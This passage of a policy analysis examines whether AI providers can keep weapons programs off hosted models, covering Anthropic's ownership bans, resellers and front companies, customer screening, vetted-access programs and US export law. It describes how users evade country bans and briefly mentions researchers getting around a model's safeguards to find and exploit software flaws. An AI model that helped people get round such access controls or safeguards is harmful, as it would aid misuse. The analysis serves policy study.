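The rule is unclear when ownership runs through a chain of companies. Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai owns 80% of a holding company in Luxembourg. The Luxembourg company owns 60% of a second holding company, in Singapore, which owns all of a software firm in Malaysia that applies for access to Claude. Multiplying the shares gives the Shanghai company 0.8 × 0.6 × 1 = 48% of the software firm, just under the threshold. But if the rule is applied link by link, the whole chain counts as Chinese, because each company owns a majority of the next. The US Treasury uses the second method to decide which companies fall under sanctions because of their owners.

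Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how to calculate indirect ownership, but the method doesn't matter here. The rule covers control in general, with the 50% threshold as one case, and the Shanghai company can outvote the other shareholders at every link in the chain. If it cut its Luxembourg stake to 40%, it would lose its majority there, and multiplying the stakes would give it only 24% of the applicant. Anthropic would then have to find some other sign of control, such as a private agreement between shareholders.

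A weapons program could avoid the ownership calculation by having a trusted person with a foreign passport hold all the shares. The control test might still apply, but Anthropic would first have to find out who that person was working for. So the rule works best against large companies that publish their accounts, which a secret program would not use.

OpenAI and Google have no comparable rule. In July 2026 both confirmed that they supplied AI to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to China's military. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), the sales were legal because US export controls covered particular organisations and places, not the models themselves.

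| Company | Customers in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Chinese-owned companies based elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused | Refused if ownership gives control from China |
| OpenAI | Refused | Some accepted, in places where OpenAI thinks it can monitor them |
| Google | Not on the Gemini API list | Accepted in Singapore and Hong Kong, on terms that forbid distillation |

US sanctions rule out most business involving Iranian or North Korean owners, whatever a company's own policy, so the three companies differ most in how they treat Chinese owners.

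### What changed in 2026

Anthropic spent much of the year enforcing the rule it had announced in 2025. In April it began asking some users for a government ID and a selfie. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes an early July *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, had reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, and that Anthropic was stepping up detection. In October users in Russia and Hong Kong lost access even when they masked their location, according to a report from Russia, *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* (Черкесова).

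Anthropic's updated policy, which took effect on November 12, excludes people and businesses in unsupported areas, as well as overseas companies controlled from those areas. Enforcement has been uneven, according to users' accounts in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). One user passed an identity check with a Chinese passport but later lost access, while others with Chinese passports kept theirs. The policy depends on residence and ownership, not nationality, and a passport is weak evidence of either. Anthropic's payment page added to the confusion. In October it offered the Chinese card network UnionPay and let users choose China as their billing region, according to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese history of Claude account bans.

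OpenAI focused more on what customers did than on who owned them. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), citing a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that in June OpenAI cut off API users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and informed the US government. Google conceded in the same investigation that geographic limits are easy to get around and not enough alone. Also in June, the US Commerce Department briefly restricted exports of two Anthropic models.

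### How people get around the bans

The simplest way to evade a block is to mask the user's location. RTÉ noted in 2025 that some people in China reach ChatGPT and Claude this way. Masking gets past the network check, but the provider can still examine the user's phone number, payment and conversation.

Resellers handle those problems for the customer by holding accounts in a supported country and passing on requests from people elsewhere. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes a fast-growing trade in China. In June 2026, WIRED found a market ranging from accounts sold on ordinary Chinese shopping sites to services that forward requests in bulk. TMTPost reports that sellers also began advertising accounts that had already passed Anthropic's identity check. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of these unofficial services,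 attributes the demand to high official prices as well as regional limits, and finds that some resellers mislabel the model they supply. A scientist who pays a reseller for a frontier model may therefore get a weaker one without knowing it.

Large companies have instead used foreign subsidiaries and cloud accounts. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that ByteDance and Ant allegedly bought access through overseas units and through Microsoft Azure. This method suits an organisation that wants reliable service and doesn't want a reseller reading its code, but it leaves more records because it requires a registered company with a bank account.

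People can also use a banned model through another company's product, sometimes without realising it, as the customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek did when those companies passed their requests to Claude. The AI company then sees the intermediary's account and has to infer from the requests that someone else is making them.

The best measure of scale is in Anthropic's S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September 2026 came from customers who broke its rules. TMTPost puts total revenue for the period at about $33 billion, so those customers would account for $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. The estimate covers all violations, not only use from banned locations, and excludes those Anthropic failed to detect,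 so it doesn't show how many users came from unsupported countries. TMTPost thinks users in China account for a considerable part but gives no figure. By mid-November, Anthropic had not published a total for account closures.

A weapons program would account for so little of the forbidden revenue that Anthropic could remove nearly all of it and still miss the program. A hundred scientists who each spent $200 a month would have paid $180,000 over those nine months, about 1/9,000 of the lower figure.

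### Do the bans hinder a weapons program?

Country bans often don't raise the price of access, though their supporters argue that they make it more expensive. *Real Money, Fake Models* found resellers offering discounts on official prices. But buying through a reseller brings interruptions, uncertainty about which model is answering, and an intermediary who can read everything. A student can put up with all of these, but the intermediary is a serious problem for a secret program, since a reseller that saves and sells conversations is arguably a worse place for its questions than the provider. The ban may therefore deter a careful program more than an ordinary user, though the provider's own logs would already have made such a program cautious.

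Supporters also argue that a ban gives companies legal grounds to act, and for weapons work this seems to me the better argument.

Under US law, accessing Claude from a banned country is mostly a breach of contract, usually punished by closing the account (新智元, *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道*, 2026). The penalty is mild, but Anthropic can impose it without showing what the customer intended. Experts dispute the purpose of the work in the five biological cases, but the users' location was reason enough to close the accounts. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days, so the effect may not last.

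Critics answer that ordinary people bear most of the burden. TMTPost describes a user in China who expected to lose their account because of their location, but lost it because Anthropic's system judged them to be under 18. In February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested serving China through an API for work such as drug discovery and energy while restricting military uses. This narrower approach would spare many legitimate users, but it would be hard to apply to biology, where a project on toxins can have the declared goal of developing painkillers.

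Blocking a whole country also makes it easier for a weapons program there to hide. A masked location or a shared account is a reason to look more closely at a customer where the model is freely sold. In a banned country, students and programmers routinely do the same to get access, so evasion reveals very little about a user's purpose.

Another criticism is that bans push demand towards Chinese models. RTÉ reported that the absence of ChatGPT had spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu, and the rush to sign up OpenAI's former customers in 2024 supports this. But Beijing blocks foreign chatbots and licenses domestic ones, so Chinese developers would have had a protected home market anyway. A Chinese weapons program also has reason to prefer a domestic model for secrecy, even without an American ban. The ban probably matters more to the civilian researchers around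 such a program, who would otherwise choose whichever tool worked best.

The claim that bans barely hinder a state is harder to judge. Russian intelligence hackers and a Chinese state security bureau used Claude despite the ban, which shows that a determined state organisation can get access. But the published cases include only those who succeeded, and nobody can count the institutes that gave up or never tried. The ban is probably a recurring nuisance for a program with money and patience. It could matter more to a small team that needs months of uninterrupted work from one model, because a team that loses its account mid-project also loses the conversations and tools stored there.

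A ban that worked perfectly would leave the governments that favour it knowing less about research in the banned countries. Anthropic learned of the five biological projects because the researchers had got past its restrictions and were using a service it could monitor. If they had run a model on their own machines, no American company would have known about the work.

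## Can an AI company recognise a customer that fronts for a weapons program?

A country ban stops only customers that the provider can trace to a banned country. A weapons program can instead buy through a front company, which hides the real buyer, in a country that the provider serves. Banks have faced the same problem for decades and handle it with know-your-customer (KYC) rules, under which they check who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with a service. AI companies have begun to adopt similar checks, mostly by choice. The checks catch careless buyers, but a front with a real office and real customers would probably pass most of them. The provider is more likely to detect such a front from how it later uses the model than from its paperwork.

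### What each check can catch

A hypothetical laboratory supplier has a dozen employees and is based in a country that all the big AI companies serve. It sells ordinary equipment to universities and also buys for a weapons institute abroad. It applies for a business account with an AI company.

The provider first checks the company's registration, its address and the identity of the person applying. This catches invented companies and stolen names, but the supplier passes because everything it submits is true. Many customers of AI companies face less scrutiny than this. The analyst Avivah Litan noted in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025) that OpenAI's check verified an organisation but not its individual users. Under a privacy policy due to take effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic could ask a small subset of users with flagged accounts for an ID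 and a selfie, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the company cut off everybody because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

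The provider can next ask about beneficial ownership, meaning the people who ultimately own or control a company, directly or through other companies. Banks commonly ask about anyone with a stake of 25% or more. This check exposes subsidiaries of known arms makers, and Anthropic's ownership rule depends on it. The supplier passes if a trusted local holds its shares. The provider has little evidence to check the answer against, because many countries keep their ownership registers closed, and since March 2025 the United States has exempted companies formed there from reporting their owners to the Treasury.

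The provider then compares the names of the company, its directors and its owners with government lists. These include sanctions lists and the Entity List, on which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts foreign organisations that need a license to receive US goods and technology. These checks catch procurement firms that somebody has already exposed, but they miss new fronts, which aren't on any list. They also flag innocent people with common names, especially names that officials spell in different ways in Latin letters.

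Asking customers what they want the model for catches those whose answers don't fit their business, such as a furniture importer who needs help with toxicology. But a supplier that fronts for a weapons institute can truthfully answer that it wants to translate manuals, write catalogues and compare prices, which is also much of what the institute's purchasing office does.

Monitoring compares a customer's declared business with how it then uses the model. A provider may notice requests far from that business, or a dozen apparently unrelated people sharing one login. Anthropic found the virologists' platform this way. The supplier can pass even this check if it sends only requests that suit a laboratory supplier, but then the institute gets only the help such a supplier would need. To get help with research, the institute has to ask for things that don't fit the cover.

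### How earlier weapons programs hid their buyers

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment, also ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. For the Libyan order, an associate in Dubai had a Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering, make centrifuge parts. The factory's owners said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Workshops in several countries worked on other pieces, so most suppliers never saw a whole centrifuge.

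US and British intelligence agencies exposed the network after years of watching it from inside, and no supplier's check of its customer did as much to expose it. In October 2003 the agencies had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where inspectors found thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had supervised production at the Malaysian factory, later said he had been passing information to the CIA.

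Iraq's biological weapons program had simpler cover. In the late 1980s a government import office bought about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria, mostly from European companies. Iraq later told UN inspectors that the material was for diagnosing disease in hospitals. In 1995 the inspectors compared suppliers' sales records with what the hospitals needed, which was less than 200 kg a year, so 39 tonnes would have lasted almost two centuries. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents. After Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the program, defected that August, Iraq also admitted that it had put them into weapons.

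A European supplier could have noticed a problem with the Iraqi order, because the quantity made no sense for the declared use. It was harder for the Malaysian factory to notice one, because oil companies do buy precision metal parts. In both cases the proof came from people who could combine what several parties knew. An AI company that sees only its own customers is like a single supplier, and it can't rely on quantity either, because honest software firms send enormous numbers of requests.

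### Why a text service differs from a shipped good

Companies that make DNA to order are a closer comparison, because their customers are scientists and their product could help someone build a dangerous virus. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, check each customer and compare each ordered sequence with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. If a sequence matches, the company asks whether the customer has a good reason to order it and a suitable laboratory, and can hold the order until it is satisfied.

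Customer screening works less well in practice than in theory. In an FBI-approved test in 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The team says it ordered in the name of an organisation that does no laboratory work, which a basic check of the customer should have revealed.

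A DNA company can check an order against a sequence database, but AI companies have no equivalent. People can phrase a question in countless ways, and the same answer can serve a vaccine project or a weapon, so classifiers can only estimate whether a request is for weapons work. Shipped goods also pass through customs and arrive at an address that inspectors can visit, as UN inspectors did in Iraq. A front that buys text needs no warehouse and can forward an answer in seconds without a customs check.

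A DNA synthesis company can't see how its product is used after delivery, but an AI company receives a new request every time a front uses its model. The people running a secret program worry that an intelligence agency might obtain the record of these requests. The same record gives the AI company repeated chances to notice that a customer is not what it claimed to be. Zero data retention removes much of this advantage.

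### Why almost all alarms would be false

Suppose a provider has one million business accounts, 20 of which are fronts, and its screening flags 90% of the fronts and 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 18 fronts and about 10,000 honest accounts, so only about 0.2% of the flagged accounts would be fronts.

If an investigator needs two hours for each flag, one round of screening takes about 20,000 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people. If the provider instead closed every flagged account without investigation, it would lose 10,000 honest customers. Catching more of the fronts would barely help, because even if the screen found all 20, only 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For half the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag only 18 honest accounts, about one in 55,000.

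A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the provider runs a second, equally accurate test on the flagged accounts, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It keeps about 16 of the 18 fronts and 100 of the 10,000 honest accounts, which leaves investigators with 116 cases, 14% of them fronts. But an honest company that looked odd the first time, perhaps because it is new and foreign-owned, will look odd again to anyone who reads the same documents. If the second test wrongly flags 30% of the 10,000, about 3,000 honest companies remain and only 0.5% of the flags are right. So a provider that has checked a customer's documents gains more from looking at how the customer uses the model than from asking for more documents.

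A company can also screen fewer accounts, such as only those that ask for fuller help with biology. Suppose 5,000 accounts ask for it, including 10 of the 20 fronts. Fronts are then one in 500 of the accounts screened instead of one in 50,000, so a much larger share of the accounts flagged by the same screen will be fronts.

| Whom the provider screens | Fronts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right | Fronts missed, out of 20 |
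|---|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts, one check | 18 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 2 |
| All accounts, two independent checks | 16 | 100 | 14% | 4 |
| Applicants for biology help, one check | 9 | 50 | 15% | 11 |
| Applicants for biology help, two independent checks | 8 | 0 or 1 | 94% | 12 |

Most of the fronts missed in the last two rows never applied, because they wanted help only with software, translation or purchasing. A provider may reasonably accept missing them, since a program has the most alternatives for those tasks.

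The 90% detection rate is generous. The screen might flag only 20% of fronts that a state has built to pass inspection, in which case the first row would show 4 fronts and 10,000 false alarms. Nobody can measure the true rate, because no provider has a set of confirmed weapons fronts to test its methods on.

### Programs for vetted users

AI companies already screen applicants who want more help with sensitive subjects. They limit this help for the general public and lift some of these limits for customers who show a legitimate need.

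In biology, Anthropic routes requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 5. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it does this because Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company is working with the US government on a program that gives life-science professionals access to its stronger Mythos-class models, and Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the first participants have enrolled. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is invitation-only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

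OpenAI takes applications for biology at two levels. For fuller use of its mainline models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms also cover controls against insider misuse, such as background checks where appropriate and a named person who oversees access, and require the customer to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. For GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life-sciences model, OpenAI requires evidence of research with a clear public benefit and a government ID check for the person applying, according to its *Request access*. Business customers and academic laboratories at US universities can apply, but a subscription alone does not give access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

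The security programs are larger and more formal, because ordinary companies need people to attack their systems in order to find the weak points. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, handling incidents, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business verification, a description of the work |
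| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations, up to 75 users | Accreditation, certified staff or past reports; background checks on staff |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Proof of authority to test such systems; in-depth review with the US government |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks. It prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and usually doesn't accept a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data. They also need separate approval before using the program for their own clients, who may not prompt the model themselves. This condition is meant to keep members from passing access on to somebody else, as a front company would.

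OpenAI's security program requires individuals to pass a government ID check and a KYC check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* says existing individual members also needed a physical security key by October 1, 2026. The key makes an account harder to steal or share, but it does not identify the owner's employer. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for organisations, says the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

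The imaginary laboratory supplier would struggle to get into the biology programs because it has no research mission and no scientists. A functioning research institute would have both. To get past vetting, a government would therefore need a real laboratory as its front, rather than a small trading company. The laboratory would have to be in a country the provider serves, and its managers would have to be willing to cooperate. Some governments could arrange that, but it takes years and involves many more people who might reveal the arrangement.

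The programs are weaker when the organisation itself intends the misuse. An applicant attests to many of its own controls, and the duty to report misuse within 24 hours works only if its managers want to stop it. These terms are useful against a rogue employee at an honest university, but a director who is working for a weapons program will not send the report.

### What the law requires

The United States came closest to a general know-your-customer (KYC) duty in January 2024, when the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal, which also covered foreign resellers, rested on two presidential orders, one from the end of the first Trump administration and one from the Biden administration. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, cloud companies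 would have had to report foreign customers' transactions that could help train large AI models for malicious hacking, and would have faced audits and civil or criminal penalties.

The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule would have done little about hosted models. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) quotes the rule's definition, which covered services on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined". Renting a server to run an open-weight model would count, but sending questions to Claude or ChatGPT probably wouldn't, because the provider has chosen the software.

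ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, objected in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the checks would be ineffective, burden American companies competing with foreign ones, and create collections of identity documents that hackers could steal. The first objection is strong when the customer fronts for a state, because a state can issue genuine documents. The rule had still not been finalised in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. By then President Trump had revoked the Biden order, and no final rule appears to have followed.

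To address this problem, BIS issued its Affiliates Rule in September 2025. The rule extended the restrictions on organisations on the Entity List, and on a separate list of military users, to any company at least 50% owned by one or more of those organisations. If three listed companies hold 20%, 20% and 10% of a fourth, the fourth falls under the rule. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing whose analysis appears in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, wrote that the number of restricted Chinese organisations rose from just over 1,100 to many thousands. Some US firms complained that they could no longer tell whether their trading partners were affected and had to suspend business with them.

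The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year from November 10, 2025, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to US-China trade relations. For now, a subsidiary that is legally separate from its listed parent doesn't automatically share the parent's restrictions. If the rule returns, it will mostly affect openly owned subsidiaries, as Anthropic's rule does.

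The newest federal rule makes customer checks necessary for some data centers. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license to supply advanced AI chips if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) therefore advises operators to review their customer checks. A weapons institute that rents a few servers to run a model for its own staff would stay far below the threshold, which equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

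None of these measures requires companies that sell access to a model to identify their customers. Three US states have adopted laws on frontier AI, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. So each provider sets its own standard for checking customers, apart from sanctions law and the "trusted partners" exemption that the government attached to two Anthropic models in June. A front that fails one company's checks can apply to another, which may never hear of the first refusal. A legal duty to verify customers would work better against such fronts if the law also let providers share the names of applicants they had rejected.

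## Is using a hosted model an export that a government can license?

When a company checks its own customers, it decides who may use its model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department took over that decision for 18 days by requiring Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use its two newest models. The department relied on export control law, which was written mainly for goods, software and technical documents that leave the country. It is unsettled whether that law applies when someone abroad sends a question to a computer in the United States, and the department withdrew its order before a court ruled. But an older part of the same rules probably forbids an American company from answering a weapons program's questions if the company knows whom it is helping.

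### How export rules apply to information

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that keeps the Entity List, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover "items", which can be goods, software or technology. Technology means information, such as a blueprint or a manual, needed to develop, produce or use another item. Most American items are subject to the EAR, but few need a license. The license requirement depends on whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The EAR do not cover published information, including published model weights.

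Sending an item out of the United States is an export, whether it goes by ship or by email. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Under this rule, an engineer in Boston who shows a controlled blueprint to an Iranian colleague has exported it to Iran. The export is to Canada if the colleague has since become a Canadian citizen, and there is no export if the colleague has a US green card.

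A release has to reveal something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release.

Part 744 of the EAR adds controls that depend on the end use. They apply even to ordinary items that aren't on any control list, such as a pump or a spreadsheet program.

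| Section | What needs a license | Weapons work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Exporting any item subject to the EAR | Nuclear explosives and some other nuclear activities |
| 744.3 | Exporting any item subject to the EAR | Long-range missiles and drones in listed countries, and most systems for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
| 744.4 | Exporting any item subject to the EAR | Chemical and biological weapons anywhere in the world |
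| 744.6 | Support by a US person, including services that involve no export | Nuclear explosives in most countries, missiles in listed countries, chemical and biological weapons anywhere |

All four apply when the exporter or US person knows about the weapons work. BIS can also notify a company that a particular transaction needs a license because the risk is too high, regardless of what the company knew.

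### Could answering a prompt already break these rules?

Section 744.4 applies only to items. A model's answer might count as technology if it contains unpublished information needed to make something. Much of the information in a model's answers is in textbooks, which would exempt it. But when a scientist uploads the results of a failed experiment and asks what went wrong, the answer may not exist anywhere else. So the case for calling an answer technology is strongest for troubleshooting, which is also the help an expert is most likely to want.

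Section 744.6 of the EAR covers services even when no item is exported. BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet did not itself fall under the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user, but that section 744.6 still applied. At the time, the section forbade US persons to perform any service they knew would "directly assist" chemical or biological weapons work anywhere in the world. BIS has since widened the wording to services that may assist or benefit such work.

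Answering prompts for money is a service, just as renting out a server is. An American AI company that knows its customer is a biological weapons program therefore probably breaks the law by answering without a license, even if answering doesn't count as an export. A separate criminal statute makes it a felony to knowingly help a foreign state acquire biological weapons.

The word "know" is hard to apply here. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids learning the facts can count as knowing them. An automatic flag on an account wouldn't normally amount to knowledge, since almost all such flags would be false alarms. An investigator who reads a customer's messages and finds a plan for a weapon clearly has knowledge. Anthropic's five biological cases, whose purpose experts dispute, fall between these two examples.

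In the same opinion, BIS wrote that the provider has no duty to ask customers their nationality. According to the Export Compliance Training Institute, companies that offer software over the internet don't have to police what happens on their servers, but they are responsible for what they know. This gives a company a strong reason to cut off a weapons program it has found but only a weak reason to look for one. A provider that has agreed not to store a customer's prompts will seldom learn enough for the rule to apply.

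### The order of June 12, 2026

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter about its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license for any export or transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere, even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. This was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without public comment. The government had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

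Unable to sort its users by nationality, Anthropic switched off both models for everybody within hours. Its other models stayed available.

The government's concern was hacking. According to Mayer Brown, a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards that let them use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), citing press reports, names the company as Amazon. It also reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow trick, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the trick had turned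 up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Neither side mentioned biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

The government did not publish its evidence. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". Kessler also said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which would review a license application, had not reviewed the letter because the law didn't require them to.

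On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained suspended until June 30, when the department ended the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

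### Is access an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act (US Code numbering), which authorises controls, including interim ones, on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the EAR, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The government has a reasonable case that the models matter to national security. Mayer Brown, though otherwise sceptical, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence.

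Both grounds still require an item and an export, and Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

| What the license covers | Whom it would stop | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who would receive a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | The government has to say which controlled items the answers help somebody develop or use |
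| Any access to the running model | All foreign users | BIS has long held that remote use is not an export |

The letter covered all access to the two models, which is the hardest of these to defend, mainly because of three BIS opinions, starting with the 2009 opinion. In 2011 BIS concluded that cloud companies don't need deemed-export licenses for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled technology (Nixon Peabody, 2011). BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software that people use online without downloading. The user sends in data and gets processed data back, so no software leaves the country. BIS applied this reasoning even to foreign government users of controlled encryption software.

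A hosted model works in much the same way, since the user gets an answer but no weights or source code.

The government could reply that a user can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to a slow release of the model itself. *Harvard Law Review* compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, yet BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't make releasing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make access to a model one.

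One could also reply that the 2009 opinion concerned different facts. In that case, customers supplied their own data, the provider could not see what they ran, and BIS warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. An AI company supplies the model, generates the answer and can usually read both sides of the conversation. But in the case BIS considered in 2014, the provider also supplied the software, and BIS still found no export of it.

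I think the government's best argument is that a model's answers may be exports. In the 2014 opinion, BIS conceded that "there may be export of technology" when results go back to a foreign user. If a model gave someone abroad instructions for building a controlled piece of equipment, those instructions could be an export even though access to the model was not. However, that would justify requiring a license only for such answers, not for helping a user in Norway with a cover letter.

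The two cited provisions are also a poor fit for the letter. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in named countries, but the letter covered every foreign person. Section 4817 provides for an interagency process, with public comment, to identify technologies that need controls, and Kessler's testimony suggests that no such process preceded the letter. Under the published law, the government therefore had a plausible claim to control the weights and some answers, but a weak claim to control all access.

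The Treasury's sanctions powers may suit services better, and US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the president from using those powers to restrict "informational materials", and according to the *Harvard Law Review*, a model's output arguably qualifies.

### The earlier control on weights

BIS had already tried to control weights in January 2025 with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was mainly about chips, but it also created the first entry for model weights on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, which required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. About 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at their full theoretical speed would need two months to perform that many operations. Companies from the United States and close allies could move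 weights between many countries without applying for a license each time, if they met certain conditions.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. But the entry for weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 19, 2026, when BIS removed it along with most of the rest of the rule, Morrison Foerster reports.

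The control on weights would have done little to limit a weapons program's access to models. No AI company was going to send weights, which are its most valuable files, to a foreign weapons laboratory, and the control didn't reach people who used a model over the internet. In practice, it would have affected where companies stored weights abroad and how well they protected them. Even now, with no entry for weights on the list, a company that knowingly sent closed weights to a biological weapons program would need a license under section 744.4.

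### The lawsuit and the bill

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction. The order would have cut off Legion's employees in Canada even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion argued the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. Legion also argued that Fable and its output are informational materials.

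Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual court review, so a challenger has to show that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left the court little to decide, and it does not appear to have ruled.

Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act. The House approved its version 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* recorded the bill as still with the Senate Banking Committee in August, and the Senate doesn't appear to have voted on it since. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable, though lawmakers sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

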